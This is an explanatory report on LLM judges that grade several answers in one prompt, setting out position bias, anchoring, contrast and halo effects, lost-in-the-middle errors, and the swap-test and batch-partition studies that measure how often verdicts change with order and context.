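# Position bias, halo effects and lost-in-the-middle errors when LLM judges grade several answers at once

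## What is batch grading, and what can go wrong in it?

An LLM judge is a large language model (LLM) prompted or trained to grade or compare texts, most often the answers of other models. Batch grading means putting several items in one prompt and asking the judge for a verdict on each in a single reply. This costs less than sending each item separately, and it lets the judge compare the items. But an answer's grade can then depend on its place in the list, the answers around it and the grades the judge has already written.

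People turned to LLM judges because open-ended work is hard to mark. A program can check a numerical answer against a key, but for an essay or a piece of advice, the alternatives to an LLM judge are often naive automatic metrics or costly human graders, according to the research organisation RAND. *A Survey on LLM-as-a-Judge* (Gu, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) similarly criticises older metrics such as BLEU and ROUGE, which count the words a text shares with a reference text and so miss much of what makes it good or bad.

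### Where the verdicts go

Many verdicts are used to compute benchmark scores. A common score is the win rate, the share of questions on which the judge prefers a model's answer to a fixed reference model's answer.

Judges also work as filters. In Anthropic's developer guide *Content moderation*, the company's model Claude rates the risk of user comments on a scale from 0 to 3. A site operator might automatically block high-risk messages and refer users with many medium-risk ones to a human reviewer.

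Developers also use verdicts to train new models. They often train a model on pairs of answers to the same question, one preferred and one rejected, so that answers like the preferred one become more likely. A judge can choose the preferred answer. *How Language Models Learn Taste* (2026) describes two public cases. For Tulu 3, OpenAI's GPT-4o rated answers from a pool of 22 models, and the top-rated answer became the preferred one. For Olmo 3, an LLM judged half of the pairs. Verdicts can also serve directly as rewards in training. *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) studies judges that check an answer against a list of weighted criteria. The reward is the total weight of the criteria that the answer meets, divided by the sum of the positive weights.

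These uses differ in how much grading error they can tolerate. Xie and Alanwar (2026), in *Judged in Company*, point out that when some items' scores rise and others fall, aggregate scores can stay almost unchanged. A benchmark average may therefore change little even when many answers are misgraded. Individual errors matter more in filtering, where each comment needs its own decision, and in training pairs, where ranking the wrong answer first teaches the model to prefer it.

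### Four ways to ask for a verdict

Take an invented question, "Why does the Moon have phases?", and four candidates, as researchers call the answers under judgment:

- **A** explains that the Sun always lights half of the Moon, and that we see more or less of that half as the Moon circles the Earth. This is correct and complete.
- **B** blames the Earth's shadow, which is wrong.
- **C** reads "Because the Moon moves around the Earth." This is true but thin.
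- **D** gives a long, well-written and mostly correct explanation, but puts the full cycle at two weeks instead of about four.

*Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (2026) describes two popular formats. Pointwise judging assigns a score to an answer, and pairwise judging picks the better of two. Listwise judging compares a whole list of answers. A pointwise judge can score each answer in a separate prompt or several answers in one prompt, which makes four formats.

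| Format | What one prompt holds | What the judge writes | Prompts for four candidates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Individual pointwise | The question and one candidate | C: 3 out of 5 | 4 |
| Batched pointwise | The question and all four candidates | A: 5, B: 1, C: 3, D: 4 | 1 |
| Pairwise | The question and two candidates | A is better than D | 6, or 12 with each pair in both orders |
| Listwise | The question and all four candidates | A, D, C, B | 1 |

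The number of pairs grows quickly: *n* candidates make *n*(*n* − 1)/2 of them, which is 45 for ten candidates.

A pointwise grade places an answer on a scale, so all four candidates could earn a 5, whereas a ranking compares the candidates, so one must come last even if all four are good. The prompt for batched pointwise grading looks much like a ranking prompt, but a 3 for candidate C should mean the same as it would if C were graded alone. In a ranking, C's place should depend on the other candidates. Whether C appears first or third in the prompt should make no difference in any format.

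A batch can also contain items other than rival answers, such as passages retrieved for one search query or possibly unrelated comments in content moderation. A prompt can instead contain a single answer and several criteria. Zhang and colleagues call this batched evaluation and contrast it with independent evaluation, in which the judge rates each criterion in a separate call. In a batched evaluation of candidate D, for example, the judge might rate accuracy, completeness and clarity in one reply, with no other answer in the prompt.

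A finding about one of these arrangements may not hold for another. Candidates A and C answer the same question, so a judge can use A to see what C is missing. Unrelated comments about films offer much less to compare, and when a prompt contains only one answer and the grading criteria, there is no other answer to compare it with.

### Why people batch

Every prompt to a judge repeats the task, the grading scale and often some worked examples. A user who grades items individually pays for that material with every item, while one who grades them in batches of 25 pays for it once per batch. *Batch Prompting* (2023), an early paper on the technique for language-model tasks in general, notes that processing *N* items in batches of *b* takes *N*/*b* calls instead of *N*.

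Pipal, Vogel and colleagues (2026), in *Researchers waste 80% of LLM annotation costs*, give an example from social science. Coding 100,000 texts on four variables, with one text and one variable per prompt, takes 400,000 calls. Putting 25 texts in each prompt and asking for all four variables at once reduces that to 4,000 calls and, by their estimate, cuts the cost by over 80%. Anthropic suggests putting several messages in one prompt when moderation doesn't need to happen in real time, but warns that larger batches might slightly lower quality.

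Some people grade answers in batches so that the judge can compare them. For *UltraFeedback*, Cui, Yuan and colleagues (2023) built a training set from about 64,000 instructions with four answers to each, and had GPT-4 score all four answers to an instruction in one prompt. They were concerned that a judge scoring each answer separately would be inconsistent, and might give a middling answer a 3 in one call and a 4 in the next. They suggested that seeing the other answers in the same prompt helps the judge keep a steady standard. The later *ActiveUltraFeedback* (2026) builds much the same kind of data and uses the same four aspects of quality (instruction following, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness), but its judge scores each answer independently.

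*AlpacaFarm* (Dubois, Li and colleagues, 2023) is an early example of batching purely to save money and time. It replaced human annotators with 13 simulated ones, five of which ran on GPT-4. The worked examples made the GPT-4 prompts long, slow and expensive, so the researchers put up to five comparisons in each prompt, and up to 20 during development. Each comparison was between two outputs for the same instruction, but the comparisons that shared a prompt concerned different instructions. The researchers numbered every instruction and output and presented some of the worked examples as a batch, because both steps improved the results. The simulated annotators supplied win rates for the models under test and, with some noise added, preferences for training them.

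### The other meaning of "batch"

Batch grading is different from the batch processing that model providers sell, in which each request keeps its own prompt. Under Anthropic's *Batch processing* terms, a customer can submit up to 100,000 requests together, usually get the results in less than an hour, and pay half the standard price. Anthropic states that its system handles each request independently. OpenAI's *Batch API* offers the same discount with a 24-hour turnaround, and OpenAI lists evaluations first among its suggested uses.

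*Open-Weight LLMs Are Often Competitive with Commercial APIs* (Hilbig, 2026) distinguishes prompt batching, which changes the text that the model reads, from a provider's batch mode, which changes how requests queue and what they cost. Submitting 1,000 answers through batch mode, one answer per request, is individual grading at half price. The two can also be combined, since a single discounted request may contain 25 answers. Researchers who report "batching" therefore need to say whether the answers shared a prompt. In this report, a batch always means items that share a prompt.

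### Why a later grade can depend on an earlier one

A language model writes its reply one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It computes each new token from the whole prompt and everything it has written so far.

Suppose the judge grades the four candidates in the order A, B, C, D. The prompt comes before the reply, so all four answers are already in view when the judge writes the grade for A. When it reaches C, its own grades for A and B are in view as well. If the instructions ask for a reason with every grade, the earlier reasons are there too. Writing *x* for the prompt and *g* for a grade, the probability of the whole set of grades is

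*p*(*g*<sub>A</sub>, *g*<sub>B</sub>, *g*<sub>C</sub>, *g*<sub>D</sub> | *x*) = *p*(*g*<sub>A</sub> | *x*) × *p*(*g*<sub>B</sub> | *x*, *g*<sub>A</sub>) × *p*(*g*<sub>C</sub> | *x*, *g*<sub>A</sub>, *g*<sub>B</sub>) × *p*(*g*<sub>D</sub> | *x*, *g*<sub>A</sub>, *g*<sub>B</sub>, *g*<sub>C</sub>).

Each factor is the probability of one grade, given everything to the right of the bar. In the factor for C, that includes the texts of A, B and D and the grades of A and B. If the judge graded C alone, only the instructions, the question and the text of C would be to the right of the bar.

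Xie and Alanwar, who give the general form of this equation, distinguish two ways a batch can affect a grade. The judge can be influenced by the texts of the other items, which they call the text channel, and by the grades it has already written, which they call the verdict channel. In a batch of 25, the judge grades the twelfth item with access to the other 24 items and its eleven earlier grades. Only the text channel can affect the first grade, because the judge has not yet written any others.

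A judge is called separable if its verdict on an item doesn't depend on the item's position, which other items share the prompt, or the order of those other items. Anyone who treats batch grading as a cheaper version of individual grading assumes the judge is separable. A model could learn to be separable, or nearly so, but generating text from left to right does not guarantee it.

### Five effects to tell apart

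Suppose that, graded individually, the candidates would earn 5 (A), 1 (B), 3 (C) and 4 (D).

**Position bias** is a change in a verdict caused by an answer's position rather than its content. If the judge prefers A to D when A comes first, and D to A when D comes first, the order determined its preference. In a batch, D might get a 4 in the last position and a 5 in the first, even though the other answers are the same.

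**Anchoring** is the pull of a judgment towards a value seen earlier. For example, a judge that has just given answer A a 5 might give the next answer, C, a 4 instead of the 3 that C usually gets. A score that someone else left in the prompt can also act as an anchor.

A **contrast effect** pushes a judgment away from what came before. C's single sentence looks thin after A's full explanation and gets a 2, but it looks fairly good after B's mistake and gets a 4. Anchoring would raise the grade of an average answer that follows a strong one, while contrast would lower it. If both operate, they can cancel out, so an unchanged average grade does not rule out either.

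In the strict sense, the **halo effect** occurs when a judge's overall impression of an item, or its rating of one trait, influences its ratings of the item's other traits. For example, answer D is well written, so the judge marks it high for clarity and then for accuracy too, despite the two-week cycle. The idea comes from research on human raters, for which *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) cites work by Thorndike from 1920. Similar marks across traits are weak evidence of a halo, because good answers tend to be good in several respects. For that reason, *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) does not accept raw correlations between trait scores as proof.

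People also use "halo effect" loosely for any spillover from one answer to the next, as when A's excellence seems to raise C's grade. That is closer to anchoring, and it has a different remedy. Grading each answer in its own prompt removes spillover between answers. But the judge would still grade D's clarity and accuracy in the same prompt, where one grade can influence the other. Separating them takes one prompt per criterion.

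**Lost in the middle** means that a model makes poorer use of material in the middle of a long prompt than of material at its start or end. Suppose the batch is forty essays on the Moon instead of four short answers, and D is in slot twenty. The judge may miss the wrong figure that it would have caught in slot one. Position bias also makes grades vary with the slot, but a judge with position bias may take in both answers fully and still favour the first, while a judge that loses the middle makes too little use of the text it is grading. D's grade may be too high if the judge overlooks its mistake, or too low if the judge overlooks its merits.

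## How much does the order of the answers change which one the judge prefers?

The standard check for position bias is the swap test. A judge compares two answers, then compares them again with their order reversed and the rest of the prompt unchanged. If the judge picks the same answer both times, the order made no difference. If it picks whichever answer comes first both times, its preference has changed, because of either the order or plain guessing.

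In published results, swapping the order of two answers changes the judge's verdict in about 1% to 77% of pairs, depending on the judge and the answers. Weaker judges tend to be less consistent, and judges in general are less consistent when the answers are close in quality.

### Scoring a swap test

*Judging the Judges* (Shi, Ma and colleagues, 2024) uses three measures. One is position consistency, the share of pairs in which the judge prefers the same candidate in both orders. If the judge may declare a tie, a tie in both orders also counts as consistent.

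Preference fairness gives the direction of the bias. It runs from −1, when the first slot wins every time, to +1, when the second slot does, and 0 means no overall lean. The published formula contains weights and a rescaling, but for two candidates it reduces to

preference fairness = (*s* − *f*) / *n*,

where *n* is the number of swapped pairs, *f* the number of inconsistent pairs that lean to the first slot, and *s* the number that lean to the second.

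Repetition stability measures how consistently a judge gives the same verdict when the same prompt is run several times. It is the share of runs that give the most common verdict, averaged over prompts. A judge that picks the first answer in two runs and the second in one scores two thirds on that prompt. Swap tests need this check because a judge that picked at random would fail about half of them without favouring either position.

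Here is an invented set of ten swapped pairs:

| Pairs | Winning slot, original order | Winning slot, after the swap | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 4 | First | Second | Same candidate wins |
| 5 and 6 | Second | First | Same candidate wins |
| 7 to 9 | First | First | Lean to the first slot |
| 10 | Second | Second | Lean to the second slot |

Six of the ten pairs are consistent, so position consistency is 0.6. Preference fairness is (1 − 3)/10 = −0.2, which is a mild lean towards the first slot. If the four inconsistent pairs had split evenly between the two slots, consistency would still be 0.6 but fairness would be 0, because the order would change just as many verdicts without favouring either slot overall.

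### The first results, from 2023

An early swap test comes from Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023), in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*. MT-Bench is a set of 80 open-ended questions in eight categories, each with a follow-up. For each opening question, the researchers had GPT-3.5 write two answers, so the candidates were very similar and sometimes even people could not tell which was better. Three judges then compared them in both orders:

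| Judge | Consistent | Leaned to the first answer | Leaned to the second answer | Unusable reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude-v1 | 23.8% | 75.0% | 0.0% | 1.2% |
| GPT-3.5 | 46.2% | 50.0% | 1.2% | 2.5% |
| GPT-4 | 65.0% | 30.0% | 5.0% | 0.0% |

These judges are long out of date, but the follow-up experiments are still useful. Part of Claude-v1's bias came from the candidates' names, Assistant A and Assistant B. Renaming them raised its consistency to 56.2% and shifted its remaining bias toward the second answer. Another experiment had the judges score each answer instead of naming a winner, which makes the comparison a batch of two pointwise grades. This raised GPT-3.5's consistency to 55.0% but lowered GPT-4's to 51.2%.

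Consistency also varied with the kind of question. It was 86% on maths and on coding, but only 42% on writing and 36% on the humanities. Judges often got maths questions wrong despite their high consistency.

The effect of order varied most with which models were being compared. Zheng and colleagues had GPT-4 compare GPT-3.5's answers with those of three other models. GPT-4 gave the same verdict in both orders on 67.5% of pairs when the other model was Claude-v1 and on 73.8% when it was Vicuna-13B, an early open chatbot. It did so on 98.8% of pairs when the other model was LLaMA-13B, which was much weaker and had no chat training.

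### Fifteen judges on two benchmarks

Shi and colleagues repeated the test on a far larger scale, with 15 judges, answers from about 40 models and over 150,000 judgments. The questions covered 22 tasks from MT-Bench and from DevBench, a software development benchmark. The pairwise tests compared every candidate with a fixed baseline, which was an answer by Vicuna-13B on MT-Bench and a human's work on DevBench.

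Most of the capable judges had a repetition stability above 0.85, and GPT-4, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.3 70B reached at least 0.95 on both benchmarks. Chance therefore explains only a small part of their inconsistency. On MT-Bench, GPT-4 gave its usual verdict 97% of the time. A judge that random would fail roughly 6% of swap tests by chance, but GPT-4 failed 18%.

The table gives position consistency for seven of the judges, with preference fairness in brackets. The last column covers prompts with three candidates, which the researchers tried with only four judges.

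| Judge | MT-Bench, two candidates | DevBench, two candidates | MT-Bench, three candidates |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.82 (+0.02) | 0.83 (−0.13) | not tested |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.82 (+0.01) | 0.76 (+0.22) | 0.67 (+0.17) |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.80 (−0.05) | 0.89 (−0.03) | not tested |
| GPT-4o | 0.76 (−0.12) | 0.80 (−0.12) | 0.68 (+0.18) |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.70 (+0.06) | 0.76 (−0.02) | 0.34 (−0.05) |
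| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0.62 (+0.23) | 0.84 (+0.03) | 0.55 (+0.33) |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 0.57 (+0.18) | 0.23 (+0.75) | not tested |

The judges in this table do not all favour the first answer, as the three judges of 2023 did. Several favour the second, and some change direction between benchmarks. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had almost no position bias on MT-Bench but a clear one on DevBench. Claude 3 Haiku failed 77% of the DevBench swap tests, nearly always by favouring the second answer. A developer therefore cannot assume a bias measured on one task holds on another, or correct every judge by penalising the first answer.

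In the researchers' statistical model, the judge, the candidates and the task predicted inconsistency. The length of the question, the answers or the whole prompt barely predicted consistency, and longer answers only slightly helped to predict which position the judge favored. But most of these prompts contained just two answers, so the result does not show that length is harmless in a batch of 25.

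Judges were much more consistent when the gap in quality between the candidates was wider. However, Shi and colleagues measured that gap from the judges' own verdicts. They calculated each candidate model's win rate, counting an inconsistent pair as half a win, and defined the gap as the distance between the win rate and one half. Part of the finding therefore follows from this definition. Inconsistent pairs pull a win rate towards one half, so a model can have a gap of 0.4 only if the judge was consistent on at least 80% of its pairs. The 2023 comparison with LLaMA-13B is better evidence because LLaMA-13B was plainly the weaker model, regardless of the swap test results.

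### Order matters most when the judge is unsure

At least 12 of the 15 judges agreed on more than half of the MT-Bench comparisons. Shi and colleagues found that position bias was more common on the comparisons that divided the judges.

A written verdict of "first" or "second" doesn't show whether the judge gave it a probability of 51% or 99%. Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*, compared two ways of combining the results of a swap test, in which the judge sees the same two answers in both orders. One method takes a verdict from each order and then combines the verdicts. The other averages the probabilities from both orders and then picks a winner. For Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, the first method agreed with the known better answer in 56.7% of pairs on the RewardBench benchmark, and the second in 73.1%.

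The two methods can differ only on pairs where swapping the answers changes the judge's choice, so the whole gain came from those pairs. The judge's preference there was usually stronger in the order that led it to the right answer. Its preferences partly reflected the answers' quality, but not enough to outweigh the effect of position.

Wang and colleagues also measured how far the judge's preference moved when the answers were swapped, on a scale from 0 to 1. When the judge explained its reasoning first, the average shift was 0.357 for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.086 for GPT-4o. Without the explanation, GPT-4o's average was almost the same, at 0.087, but its mean squared shift, which gives extra weight to large changes, fell from 0.083 to 0.037. So GPT-4o made complete reversals more often when it reasoned first, and small shifts more often when it did not.

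A smaller study, *The Coin Flip Judge?* (Yagubyan, 2026), selected 29 questions, each with two good answers that were close in quality. The answers averaged 9.3 and 9.4 out of 10 when the judges scored them individually. Two OpenAI models then compared each pair 50 times. GPT-4o-mini preferred the first answer in most runs on 21 of the 29 questions, and GPT-4.1-mini did so on 17. An unbiased judge would produce a split as uneven as 21 to 8 only about 2% of the time, but a split of 17 to 12 could easily happen by chance.

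Even the result for GPT-4o-mini is weak evidence of position bias. GPT-4o-mini always wrote answer A, so the judge may have favoured its own writing. The paper also describes answer A as the first answer but reports that the order was random from run to run, so it is unclear whether "A" means a position or a particular answer.

The repeated runs show how unstable close verdicts can be. On average, 13.6% of a judge's verdicts differed from its majority verdict on the same question. If the order of the answers varied between runs, that figure reflects both order effects and chance.

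### More than two candidates

With three or more answers, researchers test several orders instead of swapping a pair. Shi and colleagues rotated three answers so that each occupied every position once, and asked the judge to pick the best each time. They counted the judge as consistent only if it picked the same answer all three times. Consistency fell from 0.82 with two answers to 0.67 with three for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and from 0.70 to 0.34 for GPT-3.5 Turbo.

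Some of that drop occurs because the test is harder with three candidates. A judge choosing at random would pass a two-candidate swap test half the time, but would name the same winner in all three rotations only one time in nine. The fairness scores aren't directly comparable either, because with three candidates the researchers count both the second and third slots as "later", which skews the scores towards positive values.

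Wang and colleagues had GPT-4o rank six or seven answers to the same question, presented in random order. They calculated the correlation between how far apart two answers were in the prompt and which one GPT-4o preferred. GPT-4o tended to favour earlier answers slightly. When it wrote the ranking directly, the correlation was between 0.056 and 0.118 on the three datasets. When it first compared all the pairs one by one in the same reply, the correlation for those comparisons was lower, at 0.033 to 0.086. However, the direct rankings were 3 to 8 percentage points more accurate than the rankings that followed the comparisons.

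A weak average lean can coexist with very unstable decisions. Frohmann, Alavi and colleagues (2026), in *Equal Ranking Quality, Different Decisions*, measured the instability directly. They shuffle the candidates ten times, obtain a ranking from each order, and compare every two rankings using Kendall's τ. This is the share of candidate pairs that both rankings put in the same order, minus the share that they put in opposite orders. Their index, τ-PSI, is

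τ-PSI = (1 − average τ) / 2.

The index is 0 if every order produces the same ranking and 0.5 if the rankings are unrelated. Suppose one order of the four Moon answers produces the ranking A, D, C, B and another produces A, C, D, B. The two rankings agree on five of the six pairs, so τ is 5/6 − 1/6 = 2/3 and the index is 1/6. If there are no ties, the index is the average share of answer pairs whose ranking reverses between two orders.

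The researchers applied this to Qwen3-4B, an open model with four billion parameters, before training it as a scorer. Each prompt contained up to four answers to one question. The researchers supplied the list of grades themselves, with a 0 in every slot, and read off the probabilities the model assigned to the grades 0, 1, 2 and 3 at each slot. An answer's score is the average grade, weighted by those probabilities. The earlier slots always contained a 0, so the model's own earlier grades could not influence the later ones. The instability must therefore come from the texts and their arrangement alone.

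The index averaged 0.345 over five collections of questions, so about a third of candidate pairs swapped ranks between two random orders. The next table shows how this affected decisions. Its third column gives the share of questions on which the top-scored answer was right in some of the ten orders and wrong in others. The last column shows how often two orders would produce different preference data, where the top-scored answer is the chosen one and the lowest-scored is the rejected one.

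| Collection | Answers per question | Order decided whether the top answer was right | Chosen/rejected pair changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench-2 | 4 | 66.1% | 76.3% |
| RM-Bench | 6 | 57.6% | 86.9% |
| Nectar | 7 | left out of the average | 90.5% |
| PPE-MATH | 8 | 65.4% | 92.0% |
| PPE MMLU-Pro | 8 | 72.7% | 93.0% |
| Average | | 65.4% | 87.7% |

The third column would rise with more orders, because a question counts if even one of the ten orders gives a different result. The last column avoids this problem by comparing two orders at a time. For comparison, random ranking would change the pair 92% of the time with four answers and 98% with eight. Qwen3-4B changed it only slightly less often.

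Only RewardBench-2 isolates the effect of order. The other collections have more than four answers per question, so they need more than one prompt, and shuffling also changes which answers appear together in a prompt.

GPT-5.4, a much stronger model, changed the pair 48.9% of the time on average. That figure depends on how the software handles ties, because GPT-5.4 gave equal grades to nearly half of all candidate pairs. Frohmann and colleagues broke ties with a rule that ignores the order of the answers in the prompt. When they let the earlier answer win a tie, as many sorting programs do by default, the figure rose to 85.1%. Software that processes the grades can therefore add position bias even if the judge has none.

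### Why close candidates suffer most

A simple model explains the pattern. Let *d* be how much better the judge thinks one candidate is than the other, and let *b* be the bonus for being first. The better candidate leads by *d* + *b* when it comes first and by *d* − *b* after the swap, so the verdict changes only if *b* is larger than *d*.

Suppose a judge adds 1.5 points to whichever answer comes first, and would otherwise give the Moon answers 5 (A), 4 (D), 3 (C) and 1 (B). Putting D first lifts it above A, and putting C first lifts it above D, because each of those pairs is only one point apart. B stays last even when it comes first, because it is at least two points behind every other answer. This judge would look reliable in a test with clear winners but not in one with close answers. With real judges, the size and even the direction of the effect vary with the task.

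Swap-test results therefore reflect the candidates as much as the judge. If a judge is 98.8% consistent when one model is weak, that does not predict how consistent it will be when two strong models give similar answers, as often happens in comparisons between new models.

If the developer randomises the order of the answers in preference data, position bias causes some close pairs to get the wrong label but favours no model on average. If one model's answers always come first, the bias favours or penalises that model throughout the dataset, and collecting more data does not remove the error.

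Zheng and colleagues propose judging each pair in both orders and declaring a winner only if the same answer wins twice, and a tie otherwise. Using this rule to build training pairs would remove many unreliable labels, but most of the pairs it discarded would be close ones, which could teach a model fine distinctions.

In the experiment with Qwen3-4B, about two thirds of the changes in the top answer occurred on questions where the order also determined whether that answer was right. Frohmann and colleagues did not train a model on the resulting pairs, so their experiment does not show how much of this instability would remain in a trained model.

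## Does an answer's grade depend on the other items in the batch?

Students in a science class had to explain how an organism's range of tolerance relates to its optimum condition. The reference answer was that the optimum lies within the range. One student wrote "His optimum condition is in his range of tolerance", and the human grade was "correct". Qwen3-4B, a small open model, also marked the answer correct when grading it alone. When Xie and Alanwar put the same answer into three random batches of 25, the model marked it partly correct in two and correct in the third.

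The model clearly favored one grade each time. It gave "correct" a probability of 0.97 when it graded the answer alone, and "partly correct" probabilities of 1.00 and 0.85 in the two batches where the grade fell. Renaming the item labels changed neither the grade the answer got alone nor the one it got in the first batch. Rewording the first batch's instructions did not change the grade there either.

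The other 24 items were unrelated to this one, so the judge did not need to compare them with it, as it would rival answers in a swap test.

### What a separable judge would do

Xie and Alanwar describe an item's context by its slot, its membership (which other items share the prompt) and the order of those other items. A separable judge gives an item the same verdict in every context. A weaker condition requires only that the decision based on the verdict stay the same. If a site highlights reviews of four stars or more, a rating that changes from one star to two with the context breaks the strict condition but doesn't change the decision.

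A judge is separable if it grades each item using only the shared instructions and that item's text. An ordinary judge can also use the text of the other items in the batch (the text channel) and the grades it has already written (the verdict channel). The experiments below test each channel.

### How many decisions change

Xie and Alanwar used three tasks with 2,000 items each:

- **Harm.** The judge rated social media comments on a five-level scale. A comment counted as harmful from the level that covers insults and harassment aimed at a person.
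- **Short answers.** The judge compared students' science answers with reference answers and marked them incorrect, partly correct or correct. The decision was whether an answer was fully correct.
- **Stars.** The judge estimated from the text of a review how many stars the customer had given. The decision was whether it was four or more.

Each judge graded all 2,000 items individually and in three random partitions, each with 80 batches of 25. The prompts for short answers and stars stated that each item is graded on its own. The judges always wrote the most likely next token, so random sampling could not change a verdict.

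Almost any edit to a prompt changes a few decisions, so the researchers measured three baselines. They renamed the item labels, reworded the instructions, and ran the same prompts one at a time instead of together on the GPU. Running them one at a time can change the rounding inside the model, which can change a decision when the options are nearly tied.

The table shows how many decisions changed between two random partitions, with the largest baseline in brackets. The last four judges did not take the star task.

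| Judge | Harm | Short answers | Stars |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 13.3% (4.6%) | 12.9% (4.7%) | 3.9% (2.2%) |
| Qwen3-8B | 15.5% (6.2%) | 11.7% (4.6%) | 3.6% (1.7%) |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 13.0% (4.4%) | 10.7% (4.2%) | 2.9% (1.4%) |
| Granite-3.3-8B | 15.7% (5.9%) | 21.7% (8.4%) | 3.5% (2.1%) |
| GLM-4-9B | 16.2% (6.5%) | 15.6% (8.0%) | 2.9% (1.3%) |
| Qwen3-14B | 11.0% (3.8%) | 9.1% (2.8%) | |
| Qwen3-32B | 14.6% (5.5%) | 10.3% (4.7%) | |
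| Gemma-4-31B | 8.4% (2.6%) | 5.9% (1.8%) | |
| GLM-4-32B | 11.1% (3.2%) | 10.6% (4.3%) | |

On harm and short answers, a new partition changed 11–22% of decisions for the five judges with 4–9 billion parameters and 6–15% for the four with 14–32 billion. This was at least twice the largest baseline in every case except GLM-4-9B on short answers, where it was just under twice. On stars, a new partition changed only 2.9–3.9% of decisions, 1.4 to 2.0 percentage points above the baseline.

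The flip rate understates the share of items whose decisions can change with the batch. If an item passes in a share *p* of its possible contexts, two random contexts give it different decisions with probability 2*p*(1 − *p*). For *p* = 2/3, this is 2 × 2/3 × 1/3, or 44%. This probability cannot exceed 50%, so a flip rate of 15% means that the decisions on at least 30% of the items can change. When Xie and Alanwar compared six batches per item on harm and short answers, between 24.5% and 49.9% of the items received a different decision in at least one batch.

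The star task shows that the effect of batching depends a lot on how difficult the items are. Its reviews are easy to rate, and few are near the line between three and four stars. The written rating still changed for 16–21% of reviews, but about four fifths of those changes were between neighbouring ratings on the same side of the line. Batching would do little harm to a filter for good reviews, but more to a data set that records exact ratings.

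On the harder tasks, splitting the items into batches differently could change an item's verdict even when the judge's verdict on that item alone was confident. These verdicts flipped between two such splits 6–21% of the time, compared with 14–38% for items whose individual verdicts were uncertain.

Stability under small edits to the prompt doesn't guarantee stability in a batch. In an earlier run on a different sample of comments, renaming the label changed 24.2% of individual decisions for a Qwen3 model with 1.7 billion parameters, but only 1.1% for the one with 8 billion. Batching changed 24.0% of the smaller model's decisions and 12.8% of the larger one's. Above that size, the evidence is mixed. The larger Gemma and GLM models changed their decisions less often than smaller models in the same families, while Qwen3-32B changed nearly as many harm decisions as Qwen3-8B.

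### Order, slot and membership

A new partition changes an item's slot, its neighbours and their order all at once. To separate these, Xie and Alanwar also built batches that changed only some of them. The results for Qwen3-8B on harm, averaged over the three partitions, were:

| Change to the batch | What varies for the item | Decisions changed |
|---|---|---|
| Keep its slot, reorder the neighbours | Order | 9.3% |
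| Reorder the whole batch | Order and slot | 12.8% |
| Keep its slot, bring in new neighbours | Order and membership | 13.0% |
| New random partition | Order, slot and membership | 14.9% |

A new partition differs from a reordered batch only in its membership, so membership alone adds 14.9 − 12.8 = 2.1 points, or about a seventh of the flips. Similarly, the slot adds 14.9 − 13.0 = 1.9 points, or about an eighth of the flips.

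The figure for order needs a correction because it gives too much weight to the first slot, where decisions are unusually steady. The researchers measured the effect of order in five slots, including the first, so the first slot made up a fifth of the measurements but is only one of the 25 slots in a real batch. Across the five smaller judges, reordering the neighbours changed 4.0% of decisions in the first slot and 9.9–11.8% in the other four. After reweighting, order accounts for about 69% of Qwen3-8B's flips on harm. A small remainder comes from particular combinations of slot and neighbours.

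Across the five smaller judges and the two harder tasks, item order accounted for 62–80% of the flips and batch membership alone for 0–14%. Most of the instability would therefore appear even if a developer always kept the same 25 items together and only shuffled them. But shuffling cannot reveal or average out the part that comes from membership.

When the items are related, their order also matters more than which items are in the batch. Huang, Madala and colleagues (2025) studied passages retrieved for the same search query in *Contextual Relevance and Adaptive Sampling for LLM-Based Document Reranking*. They trained a seven-billion-parameter model to pick out the relevant passages in a batch. For each query, they chose one relevant passage and tested it in 30 batches of ten. They did this once with identical batches, once with the same passages in shuffled order, and once with both the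 order and the other passages changed.

The model recognised the passage in 27–28% of batches under all three conditions, so changing the batch barely affected the average verdict. The variance of its verdicts on a single query rose from 0.062 with identical batches to 0.103 with shuffled ones and 0.113 with new passages. Order therefore accounted for about 36% of the total variance, and the choice of other passages for about 9%. The rest came from random sampling of the model's replies, which varied even when the prompt stayed the same. The chance that two yes-or-no verdicts differ is twice the variance, so about 12% of pairs would disagree when the batches were identical and about 23% when the other passages were new.

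### Neighbours' texts and earlier verdicts

The first slot may be steadier because only the text channel can affect it. Xie and Alanwar tested the two channels directly by editing the judge's reply while it was being written. They stopped the reply just before a chosen item's grade, replaced part of what came before, and recorded the probabilities of the possible grades. They did this for 200 items per task, testing each in the thirteenth slot and in the last.

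The replacement verdicts and texts came from a second batch with different neighbours. On harm and short answers, replacing only the verdicts changed 7–23% of decisions, and replacing only the texts changed 9–26%. Either can therefore change a decision on its own.

The figures do not show how much the texts and the verdicts each contribute in an ordinary batch. Replacing both together changed 9–22% of decisions, and in seven of the ten combinations of judge and task, it changed fewer decisions than replacing either one alone. Replacing only one leaves the judge with grades that belong to other texts, and this mismatch may itself affect the next grade.

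Other edits show that the content of the earlier verdicts matters. Shuffling the judge's own grades among the neighbours changed 5–19% of decisions. Replacing them with the grades the judge gave the same neighbours when grading them one at a time changed only 2–12%.

A closed moderation model can test, without any mismatch, how the text of other comments affects a decision. It reads a batch of comments as shared context but answers for each one separately, so it cannot see earlier verdicts. On two sets of Chinese comments, grading in batches of 16 instead of individually changed 9.2% and 10.7% of its decisions. Running the same batches twice changed 1.7% and 1.5%.

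### How a small shift in scores changes many decisions

Xie and Alanwar explain the size of the flip rates with a threshold model. Suppose the judge has a hidden score for each item and passes the item if the score is above a cut-off. The score is the item's own average plus a shift that depends on the context. Let *D* be the share of the variance in scores that comes from the context. The scores of one item in two independent contexts then have a correlation of 1 − *D*. If the scores follow a normal distribution and the cut-off is at the median, then

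flip rate = arccos(1 − *D*) / π.

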